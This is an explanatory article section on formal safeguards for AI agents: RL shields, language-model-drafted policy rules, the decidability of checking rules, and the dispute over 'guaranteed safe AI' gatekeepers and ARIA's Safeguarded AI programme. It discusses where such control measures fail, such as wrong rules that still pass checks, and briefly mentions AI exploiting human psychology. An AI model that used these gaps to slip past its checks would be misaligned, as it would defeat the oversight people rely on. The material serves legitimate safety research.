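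When a courier's map understates the risk of a crash, crashes are what reveal the error, so some harm happens first. If the map shows no risk, one crash is enough to expose the error. If it shows a 1% risk per trip and the true risk is 5%, one crash proves little. Five crashes in 100 trips would be strong evidence, because a true rate of 1% would produce five or more only about 0.3% of the time.

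Another proposal, from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, is to lower the permitted risk when an agent starts to approach unsafe regions and raise it as the agent becomes more proficient. This may reduce unnecessary blocks, but it does not correct the model, because a route that the model wrongly rates as zero risk passes every threshold. A good record achieved with the shield on is also weak evidence of proficiency, as the docking experiments showed.

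### Rules drafted by language models

Language models can turn organisations' existing written policies into formal rules. Kamath and colleagues report that frontier models can write rules in Agent-C's language from ordinary text. He and colleagues use a model for a first draft, then inspect every rule by hand. They also check the policy clause by clause to make sure each rule about changing data has at least one formal counterpart, and add any that are missing. This check addresses the missing-rule problem for tool calls, but not for what the agent tells customers.

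Automatic translation has low measured accuracy. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language. Most of the translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. A program will accept a valid rule even if its meaning is wrong, and the agent's perfect compliance with that rule then gives false assurance.

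These percentages are a poor guide to current enforcers. The benchmark tested descriptions of planning problems, not company policies, and newer models may do much better. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty. Even a good translator's output needs review. If each rule has a 90% chance of being right and errors are independent, a policy with 20 rules has only a 12% chance of being entirely right. If reviewers correct nine in ten errors, that chance rises to 82%.

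### Checking whether a rule can ever fire

Some mistakes can be detected without knowing what the rule's author meant. A rule that can never block anything, perhaps because its conditions contradict each other, is almost certainly wrong. But Ray proved in 2026 that no tool can flag such rules for every rule set.

The difficulty arises because two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero are enough to simulate any computer program. Someone could write a rule set in which each of the agent's actions advances such a simulation by one step, and which forbids something only if the program halts. Checking whether the rules ever block anything would then require checking whether the program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

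Ray also identified a useful class of rules for which the question is decidable. Counters may only go up, and a rule may compare a counter with a fixed number but not with another counter. A counter for one recipient may not affect the rules for another. These restrictions leave finitely many cases to check. If the daily cap is £500 and amounts are in whole pounds, all totals above 500 are equivalent, so the total has 502 relevant values. Recipients do not affect each other, so it is enough to check one.

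This class includes spending caps, log-in requirements and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access. Daily limits also need a trustworthy clock. Ray proved that the memory needed for the check grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, although the check may still take a long time. A cap that subtracts refunds from the total falls outside the class because the counter has to go down.

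The result concerns the analysis of rules in advance. An enforcer can still apply rules outside the class, since it only has to update the counters and test the next call. A rule that passes the check may still be wrong. Both shop rules described above can block something, so both would have passed.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Whether anyone can write adequate rules and models matters most for proposals to rely on them for very capable AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework in which a world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the outputs against both. In the version closest to a shield, a "gatekeeper" lets an output take effect only with a valid proof that it meets the specification, and the AI itself can be completely opaque.

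Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal proofs concern a model and not the world. Engineers proved properties of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

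Dickson also argues that the most worrying harms are too complex to model. To predict exactly what a new virus does to people, one would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Disinformation is even harder to model, because a genuine photograph can mislead when someone presents it out of context. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds adds that a world model and a specification still leave the problem of showing that the model matches reality, and would rather spend that effort examining the threats directly.

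Ammann replies that a model does not need to be exact. It has to include everything that might happen, but it may also include things that never do. For example, a model can support a guarantee that the temperature stays below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell. A virus with no such protein could not infect anyone, so there would be no need to simulate the body. To avoid missing dangerous viruses, the check would also block some useful gene therapies.

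This meets the demand for a complete simulation, but the specification is now narrower. Dickson also mentions DNA inserted into human cells with gene-editing tools, which needs no viral protein to enter, so a guarantee against infection does not rule out harm.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offers a different answer in the discussion of Ammann's essay. A DNA synthesis machine could be restricted to sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. A program can check the list exactly, and the board, not the machine, would judge what is harmful. Each new sequence would have to wait for approval. This design is workable for dangerous equipment, but it avoids the modelling problem without solving it.

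Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. It is also a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, and a better fit for power grids, supply chains and software. Critics in the same discussion call the case for guarantees inconsistent, because advocates cite well-understood systems to show that guarantees are feasible but dangerous general-purpose AI to show that they are necessary. One commenter asks how anyone would write a specification that stops an AI from exploiting human psychology. Ammann's essay includes that danger in its scope, but nobody in the dispute has supplied such a specification.

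The proposal is therefore most convincing as a way to protect particular systems from AI, or to use AI within them. The main test is Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple initially led. It originally planned to fund specialised machine learning as well as mathematical tools, but it cancelled the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway.

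Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes the new plan. The £18 million set aside for machine learning now goes to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models. Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme has turned to making society more resilient. It is focusing first on cybersecurity, where formally verified software has already withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

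The plan accepts part of the argument made by Dickson, who predicted that AI would help with proofs but that modelling and specification would remain the hard part. According to the 2026 thesis, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, so the plan funds tools that help people write and audit them. Starting with software also avoids the hardest modelling problems, since a program is already a formal object. Success with software would show that proofs can scale to large systems, but not whether anyone can specify harm to people.
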